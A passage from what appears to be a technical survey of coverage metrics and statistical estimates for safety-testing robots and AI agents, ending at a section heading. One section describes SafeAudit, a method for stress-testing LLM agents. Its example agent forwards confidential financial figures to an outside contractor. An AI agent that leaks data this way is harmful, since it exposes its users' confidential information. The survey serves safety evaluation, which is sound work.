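This is about 3/p_new for 95% and 4.6/p_new for 99%. It closely matches the first two rows and is about 10% below the simulation in the last row.

The engineers in the example have 50,000 recorded scenarios. They can stop if they only care about types that make up at least 1 in 10,000 scenarios, since a type that common would have appeared with 99% probability. But 50,000 scenarios are far too few to cover types that occur once in 100,000.

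In the kitchen example, one command in 100,000 sends bleach to the tray with a child present. Testers would need to record about 300,000 commands to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such command. At 20 commands a day per household, that would take 41 years with one household or 15 days with 1,000.

The calculation assumes independent samples, but commands from the same home are not independent. The bleach command will never come up in a home without children but might come up every week in one with a toddler. Hauer and colleagues state this assumption and similarly warn that collecting more driving data in flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

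The result also depends on how the engineers sort scenarios into types. If their software files every command under "move an object", the bleach command will never appear as a new type. Three of the four distributions in the experiments are fictional. The fourth comes from US driving data that researchers had already sorted into six types by hand, so there was no way to discover a seventh. Seeing a scenario type also does not test it, and Hauer and colleagues leave open how many tests each type needs.

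### Scene graphs

A category such as "cut-in" describes one or two vehicles, but a busy junction has many. A scene graph can represent all of them, with objects as nodes and the relations between them, such as "follows" or "is in the next lane", as edges. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) used the spatial relations in single scenes to measure coverage, and *STADA* (2026) extends this to requirements about how a scene changes over time.

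In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) defined 18 small graphs by hand, each representing a typical traffic situation with two to five road users. Their software checks whether each small graph occurs inside the graph of a recorded scene, however many other vehicles are present. They applied it to 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset recorded in six US cities, and 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Overall node coverage was 62%, which seems to mean that 62% of the road users belonged to at least one of the 18 situations.

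Comparing the two datasets, with the real recordings as the denominator, was more informative than the overall figure because it showed what the simulation lacked. A "cut-out" at an intersection, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. Even for situations found in both datasets, the simulated scenes did not include some of the speeds recorded on real roads.

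For a kitchen, a small graph could consist of bleach, a tray and a child, with the edges "on" and "within reach of". It would match any scene with that arrangement, however many other objects the scene contains. This is more flexible than the kitchen grid, where each test case has exactly one object and one destination. The software has to check the graph again after the robot has acted, because the bleach is still in the cupboard when somebody gives the command.

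Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn whole graphs into embeddings. They made two altered versions of each graph by randomly removing about a tenth of the edges, and trained the network to place the two close together. This makes the embeddings insensitive to small differences between graphs, but in a kitchen, a small difference might be the edge that puts the bleach within a child's reach.

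### Situation coverage

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose a measure for robots in general, though their worked example is a car. They argue that covering a robot's code or its written requirements can miss situations that its developers never considered. They imagine a delivery robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a crash. Its plan relies on the grass to slow it down, but snow covers the grass, and the robot slides towards a group of children with a sledge. If nobody thought of snow, neither the code nor the requirements deal with it, so tests could cover both completely without including snow.

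Situation coverage is the share of listed external situations that the tests include. In the worked example, roads can leave a junction in four compass directions, which gives 15 junction shapes, one for each way of choosing at least one direction. The car also has to deal with four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. Covering each shape and each type separately gives 19 items to cover, while covering every type at every shape gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. With eight compass directions, there would be 255 shapes and 1,020 combinations.

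Alexander and colleagues want a coverage measure to produce a percentage, with 100% achievable in practice. This rules out "share of all faults found", because nobody knows how many faults there are, and "share of all possible road maps", because there are too many to cover.

They also discuss whether to fill a box before or after a test. Before a test, testers can only tell that the map contains a lorry and a T-junction. Afterwards, they can tell whether the car met the lorry there and had to react to it. The choice matters for VLAs. If a box counted only when the robot had picked up the dangerous object, OpenVLA, which could do few of the tasks, would probably have left many of Chang and colleagues' 91 hazard scenes uncovered.

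Every box depends on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in every situation in the box. They give a counterexample in which a car that ignores the length of lorries might cause a collision only when the lorry comes from the north and the car from the east, so a test with other directions would fill the box but miss the fault. They therefore recommend situation coverage only alongside other criteria. Two later experiments with simulated cars support that caution. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* reports that tests guided by situation coverage were only very slightly better than random ones at finding planted faults, and *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) reports no advantage.

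### Trajectory coverage on a table top

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms controlled by VLAs. They found no coverage metric for VLAs or for robotic manipulation, so they adapted trajectory coverage from a method for testing automated driving. Their version measures the share of positions on the table where the tests have placed a target object. *FATE-VLA* later used trajectory coverage too.

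Wang and colleagues generated random scenes for four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object on another. Coverage was 9% to 10% after 10 scenes, 62% to 66% after 100, and 100% after 1,000. They took this to indicate that "our generated test scenes are sufficient", but they call the metric a pragmatic choice that may not be the best one.

Simple probability can explain all three figures. If a table has 100 equal squares and each test puts an object on a random square, the expected coverage after n tests is

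C = 1 − (1 − 1/100)ⁿ

This gives 9.6% after 10 tests, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. The scores are therefore what one would expect from sampling at random from about 100 equally likely cells, and they would be the same for any robot. Smaller cells would lower them, as in the earlier *FATE-VLA* example.

The same study also tested changes in lighting and camera position, which trajectory coverage cannot register because the objects stay in the same places. Seven VLAs first ran the 1,000 scenes for each task and passed 1,434 of the 28,000 runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated the passed runs three times with brighter or dimmer light, 61% still succeeded on average. With the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees about each axis, 34% succeeded.

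Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the team ran each scene only once under the original conditions and repeated only the successes. But chance alone would not explain why moving the camera caused so many more failures than changing the light.

These results are outdated as evidence about VLAs, since the seven models date from 2022 to 2024 and the best of them picked up the right object in only 34% of scenes. But the problem with the metric does not depend on the models. A better robot tested in the same 1,000 scenes would also get 100% coverage, whether or not it still worked when the camera was moved.

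Including light and camera position as factors would make the score reflect whether the tests varied them. With five levels of light and five camera positions, the 100 squares become 2,500 cells. The original 1,000 scenes, all with standard light and a standard camera position, would then cover 4% of the cells.

### Roads and homes

The measures from car testing depend on conditions that roads mostly meet and homes mostly don't.

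An automated car's task is always to drive to its destination without hitting anything or breaking traffic rules, although the situation changes from moment to moment. A household robot gets a new task with every command, so its operational design domain (ODD) would have to describe acceptable requests as well as rooms and lighting. A manufacturer could exclude homes with children, much as a carmaker excludes snow, but the robot would then have to detect when a child visits.

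Driving datasets also record exposure, meaning what drivers encounter and how often. HighD contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving, and Argoverse 2.0 has 250,000 recorded scenes of 11 seconds each. By contrast, the robot model RT-1 was trained on 130,000 demonstrations of tasks that researchers chose, which reveal little about what a family would ask for. Logs from household robots could eventually fill this gap, though people may stop asking for things that the robot does badly, and their requests would change again once it improved.

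Car testers can draw on decades of accident research for their scenario categories. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) took its categories from a large US study that fitted ordinary cars with instruments and sorted dangerous encounters into 95 kinds of conflict. International standards list terms for describing an ODD and tags for scenarios. Car testers have not settled on a single list. De Gelder and colleagues use ten categories, for example, while Mühlenstädt and Bause use 18 graphs, but the disagreement is mainly about how finely to divide the same traffic. By contrast, the three household hazard lists compared earlier differ in whether they include fire and poisoning at all.

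Finally, testers need to know what counts as correct behaviour. A collision is a failure on any road, and where the rules are unclear, engineers can compare the system with a competent driver. An example in ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* does this for an automated lane-keeping system. Whether a robot should hand over a knife in a kitchen depends on who is asking and why. Testers could also compare the robot with a careful person, but they would need a new comparison for each kind of task.

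### A robot with a narrow job

A robot with one job in a closed workplace is more like a car on a motorway than a household robot. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) applied situation coverage to a simulated robot arm that carries small metal parts between a bench and a welding machine while a person works nearby. They used a conventional safety analysis to list the situations, which were three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe actions, such as moving while somebody is in the way. They also split these situations into simple conditions, such as "the operator is in the cell" (the robot's work area), and measured what share of the true–false combinations of any two conditions had occurred.

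Random testing and five guided searches were each given 1,000 runs. All six methods reached all five situations and covered about 55% of the paired combinations. The guided searches were hardly better than random testing, perhaps because the setup was so hazardous that accidents were easy to find. Some of the missing combinations were impossible, since the operator cannot be at the bench and the welding machine at once.

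The list was more useful for checking the safety analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected every hazard to follow one of the unsafe actions, but in many runs a hazard occurred without one. In some, the operator walked into a stationary arm, which the analysis had missed because it counted only the robot's movements as actions. In others, the arm reached outside its work area and hit the operator. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) has since applied situation coverage to another enclosed workplace, a mine inspected by a drone.

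Most of the measures from car testing could work for a VLA in such a place. The employer can define the ODD and enforce it with fences and fixed lighting. The objects, positions and people are few enough to list, so situation coverage and scene graphs have a meaningful denominator. The robot's log records exposure, which time coverage and the coupon collector's calculation need. A robot that handles 2,000 items per shift would reach 30,000 in 15 shifts, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a type of item that makes up 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the items arrive in a well-mixed order, so an autumn test could miss garden chemicals that the warehouse sells only in spring.

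Trajectory coverage is also less misleading when the lighting and camera stay the same, but a knock that moves the camera a few centimetres could invalidate the results without changing the coverage score.

Language remains the hardest part to limit. If workers can say anything to the robot, the list of possible situations is again unlimited, even inside a fence. An employer can avoid this by restricting the robot to a fixed menu of commands, which turns the instruction into a factor with a known number of values. That would be acceptable for a robot that loads a welding machine, but it would remove the main reason for putting a VLA in a home.

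## Evidence on whether coverage tracks the finding of failures

Adding almost any test to a suite can both raise its coverage and find more failures, so the two can rise together because the suite is larger. In the kitchen example, two of the 96 cells contain the bleach hazard. A suite of 10 randomly chosen cells has 10% coverage and a 20% chance of including at least one of them, while a suite of 48 has 50% coverage and a 75% chance. Coverage therefore seems to predict whether testers find the hazard when suites differ in size, but all suites of 48 different cells have the same coverage, and a quarter of them miss the hazard. A fair comparison needs suites of equal size, and most experiments that compare such suites were done on ordinary software.

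### 31,000 Java test suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests. They drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on) from these tests. They measured how well a suite finds faults by using mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate error, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

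Kendall's τ is 1 if two measures rank the test suites in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When suite size was ignored, τ between coverage and the share of mutants killed ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Holding size fixed always lowered τ. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero.

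The pair also counted only the mutants in code that a suite had executed, to see how thoroughly the suite checked the code it reached. Among suites of the same size, this measure mostly had a low correlation with coverage. For the database HSQLDB, τ was −0.35 even without controlling for suite size, because the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code without killing many of the mutants in it.

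All three kinds of code coverage in the study ranked the test suites almost identically, so the stricter kinds were no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps developers find under-tested code, but that high coverage is a poor target.

The study excluded every mutant that the developers' full test suite did not detect, which was 35% of the mutants in one program. Some of these mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them, but others may be faults that the developers had no test for. This exclusion matters for hazard testing because it means the results provide little evidence about failures that existing tests cannot find.

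### Grading suites and choosing tests

Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite at the same conference, in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared existing suites across 250 Java projects, because developers seldom compare several suites for the same program. Statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed, and adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve its predictions. Inozemtseva and Holmes cautioned that coverage and size may be too closely linked for such a model to separate their effects.

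*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that Holmes and Gopinath worked on together, tries to resolve the contradiction. It argues that suite size is not a confounder (a common cause of both coverage and fault finding). Developers write tests to exercise something new, not to reach a set number, and the suite grows as a result. Holding size fixed also removes much of the variation in coverage (all of it, for kitchen suites of 48 different cells), so a low correlation may only mean that little variation was left.

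There is a further problem when the outcome is whether a suite finds one particular fault. The usual (Pearson) correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score has a ceiling below 1:

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π · p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that find the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling on the correlation is 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. In one real program, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal one particular fault. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure of suite quality could not correlate above 0.56 with finding the fault.

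This objection doesn't apply directly to the 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which measured the share of mutants each suite detected. It would apply to a robot study that recorded only whether each suite found the bleach hazard.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults from five Java programs. Their software went through the available tests in random order and kept each one that added coverage. They compared the resulting suite with one of the same size chosen purely at random, and repeated the selection 100 times for each fault. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. But reaching full coverage was a poor reason to stop adding tests. When the team cut suites that had found a fault down to just enough tests for full coverage, the smaller suites were substantially less likely to find it.

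The two sets of results are compatible. In ordinary software, a coverage score is unreliable for comparing random test suites of equal size but useful for choosing which test to add next.

### Neuron coverage and image diversity

Coverage is a useful guide for testing code partly because inputs that run the same statements often fail together. There is less reason to expect this of neural networks, because a tiny change to an image can change the answer while leaving most of the network's activity the same.

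Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues (2017) argued that it measures the thoroughness of testing better than code coverage does, partly because full coverage is harder to reach. In their tests, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. This shows that more testing could raise the score, but not that tests with higher scores find more failures. Later metrics, including several in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach.

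Evidence against these metrics grew quickly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the limited correlation its title describes. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural inputs.

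Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* that most of the favourable evidence came from adversarial inputs, which are images deliberately altered to fool a network. They tested five networks on natural images from four datasets and calculated correlations separately for each test set size. They found no correlation between neuron coverage and the number of distinct faults.

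Geometric diversity, the determinant measure from the section on embeddings, did better. The team computed it on image features from a separate network, VGG-16. It was positively correlated with the number of faults and took less time to compute than neuron coverage. However, part of the correlation may come from how the team counted faults. They identified distinct faults by grouping misclassified images with similar features, and a set of images with widely spread features will tend to fall into more groups.

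In *DeepGD* (2023), the same group selected images for both diversity and the network's uncertainty about them. The selected sets revealed more faults than sets chosen by nine other methods. This supports using the two criteria together, but not necessarily diversity alone, because uncertainty is a more direct sign of likely failures.

The correlation studies give reason to doubt the analogy between neuron coverage and statement coverage in ordinary code, where executing more statements gives more chances to find a fault. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses this analogy to motivate neuron coverage.

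### Failures and kinds of failure

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped the misclassified images because many of them fail for the same reason, so a simple count would exaggerate what a test set had found. The same applies to robots. Suppose one kitchen suite produces 40 failures, all because the gripper slips on the kettle's handle. Another produces five: a slipping kettle, bleach on the child's tray, a knife offered blade first, a mug left on the edge of the counter and a cloth dropped on a lit stove. A better grip would prevent all 40 failures in the first suite, so it has found one problem for the developers to fix, while the second has found five.

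The number of kinds of failure found depends on how people group the failures, much as coverage depends on how they define the cells. A knife that the robot drops and a knife that it offers blade first are one kind if people group failures by object, but two if they group them by cause.

The way failures are grouped into kinds should also be independent of the coverage metric under study. If researchers treat each cell of the grid as a separate kind of failure, a suite that reaches more cells has more chances to be credited with finding different kinds, whether or not the cells correspond to different problems.

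### More failures at the same coverage

Kanwal and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence for robots because they report failures and trajectory coverage for the same generated scenes. In each search, a VLA-controlled robot attempted to pick up objects in 200 simulated scenes, with seven different objects in all. The robot failed if it did not grasp and lift the object. The team repeated every search ten times.

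They compared six search methods. One chose scenes at random, and another chose scenes far from earlier ones. The other four added a model that learned from earlier runs which scenes were likely to fail, either a decision tree or a random forest, which averages many trees. The "sorted" versions rank candidate scenes by distance and run the first one that the model expects to fail. The "weighted" version runs the candidate with the highest score

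α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is the predicted probability of failure, d is the distance from earlier scenes on a scale from 0 to 1, and α rises during the search to at most 0.85.

The table shows the median failure rate and trajectory coverage for three of the four VLAs.

| Search | GR00T N1.6: failures | Coverage | EO-1: failures | Coverage | π0: failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
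| Random | 35.6% | 86% | 36.7% | 82.8% | 54.0% | 82.8% |
| Distance only | 36.5% | 86% | 38.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 83.2% |
| Distance, decision tree | 64.8% | 86% | 56.6% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Sorted, decision tree | 62.8% | 78.1% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 65.1% | 84.2% |
| Sorted, random forest | 65.3% | 86% | 60.0% | 81.3% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| Weighted, random forest | 62.8% | 86% | 59.6% | 83.1% | 73.7% | 83.1% |

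Failure rates and coverage do not rise and fall together. For GR00T, the failure rate nearly doubled while coverage mostly stayed at 86%. Across the six methods, τ between failure rate and coverage is −0.2 for EO-1 and about −0.1 for π0. The fourth VLA, OpenVLA, has a τ of 0.6, but it failed in 95% to 98% of scenes whatever the method, and a τ that high could easily arise by chance with only six methods.

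This shows that testers can find many more failures without raising coverage. Raising coverage could still help, but coverage varied too little to test this. Even the method designed to spread scenes out had about the same coverage as random selection, and it found only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points more failures on these three VLAs. A proper test would have to compare suites with, say, 30%, 60% and 90% coverage.

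The coverage metric may also depend partly on how well the robot performs. With random scenes, coverage was 67% for OpenVLA and at least 83% for the other three, although all four received scenes from the same generator. This may be because the metric includes positions to which the robot moves an object. If so, a robot that fails to pick things up would get a lower coverage score, which would hide a positive link between coverage and failures.

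The team did not classify failures by cause, but it counted the objects involved. For GR00T, the sorted search with a random forest found nearly twice as many failures as random scenes did, but on slightly fewer objects (85% compared with 96%). The weighted search found failures on 97% of the objects, with a failure rate of 62.8%. The sorted search had a higher failure rate, so a tester who looked only at that rate would have chosen it.

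The earlier results on situation coverage for simulated cars and on Q-DIG's archive also give little support to coverage as a guide.

### Unsafe behaviour after the benchmark rules

Another approach is to look for what a test suite misses. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or banking. Its system, SafeAudit, searches for unsafe behaviour that an existing benchmark would not have helped developers prevent.

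It uses a measure called rule-resistance, which works as follows:

1. For each test case in the benchmark, a language model writes a safety rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. Software picks a small set of rules that together handle the benchmark's unsafe cases, and people remove duplicates. This leaves 7 to 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel.
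3. A language model writes 500 new test cases for the same environment and tools.
4. The rules go into the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, the agent repeats the cases that are still unsafe, and the software removes any that have become safe.
5. The uncovered rate is the number of cases that are still unsafe after the last rule, divided by 500.

In one example, a user asks the agent to forward confidential financial figures to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the figures to the contractor because the contractor is listed first. A rule requiring the agent to ask when a search returns several people would probably prevent this, but a rule against obeying suspicious emails would not.

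Chen, Yan and colleagues applied SafeAudit to three benchmarks, 12 environments and three agents. They summarise the result as more than 20% residual unsafe behaviour, but the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78%. It exceeded 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations of environment and agent, and in none of the 12 that used the benchmark AgentHarm. The rate was usually higher with SafeAudit than with two simpler ways of generating cases.

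These percentages are shares of the 500 generated cases, and the prompt tells the model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block. They don't measure the share of all unsafe behaviour that the benchmarks miss, or the share of real requests that would end badly. The rate also depends on how well the agent applies the rules, as well as on any gaps in the tests. In the travel environment, it was 46% for Qwen3-32B but 8% for GPT-5 on the same benchmark. All these models are now old, and an agent that is better at applying rules to new situations would make the same benchmark look more complete.

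The team also counted kinds of failure, labelling each case by how the fault arose (for example, ambiguity or outdated information), the step at which it occurred, and the detail that separated the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases had a combination of labels missing from the benchmark. This is better evidence of gaps than the uncovered rate alone, though finer labels would make more cases count as new.

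Rule-resistance could work for a robot whose controller follows written rules, such as the general vision-language models that Chang and colleagues tested. If the kitchen tests yield the rule "MUST NOT put bleach within a child's reach" and the robot still obeys the indirect request to leave "the cleaning stuff" where the child is sitting, either the rules have a gap or the robot failed to apply them. The method is less suitable for a VLA that largely ignores its instructions, because adding a rule might not change its behaviour.

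### An experiment for hazards

None of these studies measures whether higher coverage finds more kinds of harm from a robot. Researchers could test this as the Java studies did, by running a large pool of tests once and then drawing many suites from the recorded results. Running each kitchen cell ten times would take 960 runs, after which a computer could compare thousands of suites without further runs. People who did not know the coverage scores would decide which runs caused harm and group the harms by cause.

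The comparison should include test suites selected at random, by coverage, by diversity, and by a model that predicts harm. Each method should get the same amount of robot time, since Chen, Gopinath and colleagues warn that the number of tests is a poor measure of the resources needed to run them. The outcome would be the number of distinct hazards each method finds, reported with their severity.

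The kitchen grid suggests that the benefit of pair coverage will depend on how many factors a hazard needs. If the tray tips over whenever the robot puts the kettle on it, whoever is in the room, the hazard needs two factors and occupies six cells. A suite of 16 random cells has a 68% chance of including at least one of them, while 16 tests that cover every pair are certain to. The bleach hazard needs three factors, and the chances of including it are 31% for random cells and 33% for an arrangement like the earlier one, with people assigned at random. Pair coverage would therefore look excellent in an experiment with mostly two-factor hazards and nearly useless in one with mostly three-factor hazards.

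The pool also needs hazards that are missing from the coverage list. Researchers could add scenes with a cat or a wet floor and count each one towards one of the original 96 cells, as would happen in a real test if its designers had not thought to record the cat. They could then check whether suites that cover more of those 96 cells find more of the added hazards than lower-coverage suites that take the same robot time.

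## Statistical estimates of the hazards not yet seen

The kinds of harm that occur only once in a series of tests give some information about the kinds that have not occurred. If a robot's testers keep seeing the same few accidents, they have probably found most of what their way of testing can find, but if nearly every accident is of a new kind, many more kinds probably remain. Statisticians have a simple formula for estimating what remains unseen. It needs no list of hazards or measure of distance between test cases, but the test cases must be drawn at random.

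### The Good–Turing estimate

I. J. Good published the formula in 1953. It came out of codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The formula estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw belongs to a class not seen so far. If f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once in n draws (the singletons), then

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

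To see why, suppose we set aside one of n + 1 independent draws at random. Its class is missing from the other n draws exactly when that class appears only once in the full sample, and the chance of picking such a draw is f₁/(n + 1).

The algebra gives the same result. If class i has probability pᵢ, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The same class occurs exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all classes and dividing by n + 1 gives an exact identity, which *Forking* (2026) uses to study the training of language models:

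E[f₁ in n + 1 draws] / (n + 1) = E[missing mass after n draws]

Testers who have made only n draws use f₁/n, which on average equals the missing mass after n − 1 draws and so slightly overestimates the missing mass after n. This equality holds for any number of classes with any probabilities, provided the draws are independent and the probabilities don't change.

### Software testing as species discovery

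*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate into software testing through an analogy with ecology. Ecologists trap insects in a forest, sort them into species and estimate how many insects belong to species they have not caught. When a fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs, each input corresponds to an insect, and what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the species.

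In one example, a fuzzer spent 12 hours on a library for reading JPEG images. It generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, 95 paths had occurred exactly once among 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen below 1 in a million.

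Böhme uses the chance of a new species as an upper bound on the chance of a new error. If species are defined partly by whether the program crashed, the first input to crash it will belong to a new species. Until that happens, a crash cannot be more likely than a new species.

Böhme (2018) argues in *Assurance in Software Testing* that modern statistical tools do not assume continuity. The Good–Turing estimate requires only that future inputs come from the same source as past ones, even if similar inputs behave differently. Böhme is responding to an older objection to such extrapolation, which is that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly, whereas a program may do something quite different on the next input. The objection applies to VLAs too, since a tiny change in the starting position can make one fail.

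### A thousand commands in the kitchen

Suppose testers draw 1,000 commands and scenes at random from real use, run each once and sort the results by the kind of harm. These numbers are invented:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| No harm | 960 |
| Broken dish | 24 |
| Spill on the floor | 11 |
| Pinched finger | 2 |
| Scalded hand | 1 |
| Scorched cloth | 1 |
| Cat's tail under a wheel | 1 |

Three kinds of harm occurred once each, so the estimated missing mass is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At 20 commands a day, a household would meet a new kind of harm after about 17 days on average. The chance of any harm is much higher, about 4%, because most harmful runs repeat a kind the testers have already seen.

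"No harm" has to be a class because n counts every run. If the testers recorded only the 40 harmful runs, the formula would give 3/40, or 7.5%, which is the share of harmful runs, rather than of all runs, that would be of a new kind.

One appearance is rarely enough to understand a hazard, especially with a robot that behaves differently from run to run. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include situations that a machine-learning system has met, but too few times. Good's method estimates the total probability of classes seen exactly once as 2f₂/n, where f₂ is the number of classes seen exactly twice. Here f₂ is 1 (the pinched finger), so outcomes that the testers have seen fewer than twice have a total probability of about 0.3% + 0.2% = 0.5%.

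The same counts can also supply a denominator for coverage. Böhme uses a formula from the statistician Anne Chao, which estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) classes remain undiscovered. For the kitchen, this gives 9/2 = 4.5 further kinds of harm on top of the six in the table, so the testers have found at most about 57% of all the kinds. This figure is fragile, because one more kind seen twice would halve the estimate of further kinds to 2.25.

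None of these estimates includes severity. The 0.3% could consist of scorched cloths or of poisoned children.

### How large the error can be

McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 how far the estimate can be from the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate their guarantee, because the facts that appear only once in a model's training data help to predict how often it will make facts up. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

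1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 tests and 1.6 points for 100,000. After their 1,000 commands, the testers can be confident only that the missing mass is below about 16%. Reducing the margin to 0.3 points would take nearly three million tests, or more than five years of continuous running at one minute per test.

Better mathematics can shrink the 16-point margin by a factor of about five at most if the margin has to hold for every possible robot. If a robot did no harm in half its runs and caused a completely new kind of harm in each of the others, the number of singletons would vary like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points. Any fixed margin for this estimate must be at least that wide to cover such a robot.

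A margin that depends on the data can be much smaller, because a missing mass of 16% would almost certainly have produced far more than three singletons. If the number of singletons follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events often do, three singletons are compatible with an expected number between about 0.6 and 8.8, which would put the missing mass between 0.06% and 0.9%. This interval is approximate and wide, but it is far more useful than an upper bound of 16%.

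Replacing the Good–Turing formula seems less promising. According to *Besting Good–Turing*, earlier work showed that the formula performs nearly as well as an ideal method that has prior information about the true probabilities, although nobody has proved that it cannot be improved.

### A bound for real users

The result also depends on who or what does the sampling. Böhme's estimates apply only to the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions in which it generates them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who try out software before its release. The probability of a defect is then the share of users who encounter it. Developers don't have to estimate the distribution of uses separately, because the sample already reflects how people use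 the software.

If a computer picks the kitchen robot's tests at random from the 96 cells, one test in 48 puts bleach on the tray with a child present, compared with one command in 100,000 in the earlier example of real use.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe f₁/n as a conservative upper bound because it treats every singleton as if it came from an endless supply of unseen defects. But the bound holds only on average. They tested it on simulated software with 20 equally common defects:

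| Draws | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 draws, the supposed upper bound was too low almost half the time. The small gap between the averages comes from a single draw, as the identity above implies.

The 89% in the last row comes almost entirely from samples in which the bound could not fail. In about 89% of the samples, all 20 defects had appeared, so the true missing mass was zero and any estimate would have been high enough. In the rest, at least one defect was missing, so the true missing mass was at least 5%. The estimate can reach 5% only if there are five or more singletons, and the average number was 0.6, so the bound failed in nearly every sample that was missing a defect.

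Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error, which would bring back the wide margins of the previous section. They also cite a proof that nobody can estimate the missing mass consistently without assumptions about how common the rare classes are.

It is also unclear what n counts. In the simulation, the probabilities of the 20 defects add up to 1, so every draw is an encounter with a defect and users without problems never appear. The result is the share of defect encounters that would be new, like the 7.5% in the kitchen, but the paper presents it as a share of users. Reading the 7.5% as a share of users would overstate the kitchen robot's risk by a factor of 25. That is safer than understating the risk, but it could keep a developer testing long after reaching the intended target. Also logging uneventful uses would solve the problem.

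The logs have to be automatic, because people report most defects only once, even when many users encounter them. In a public bug archive with one entry per defect, every defect is a singleton and the estimate is 100%.

One defect can also mask another. A robot that cannot grip a bottle, for example, will never put bleach on a tray. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this does not affect the bound, since a masked defect can reach no more users than the defect that masks it. That is true of the current version, but a common, known defect is not a singleton, so the estimate leaves out any defects it masks. In tests by Chang and colleagues, OpenVLA's harm rate rose from 1% to 11% after training on harmless demonstrations. Testers therefore need a fresh sample after each round of training.

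### When the search learns from its results

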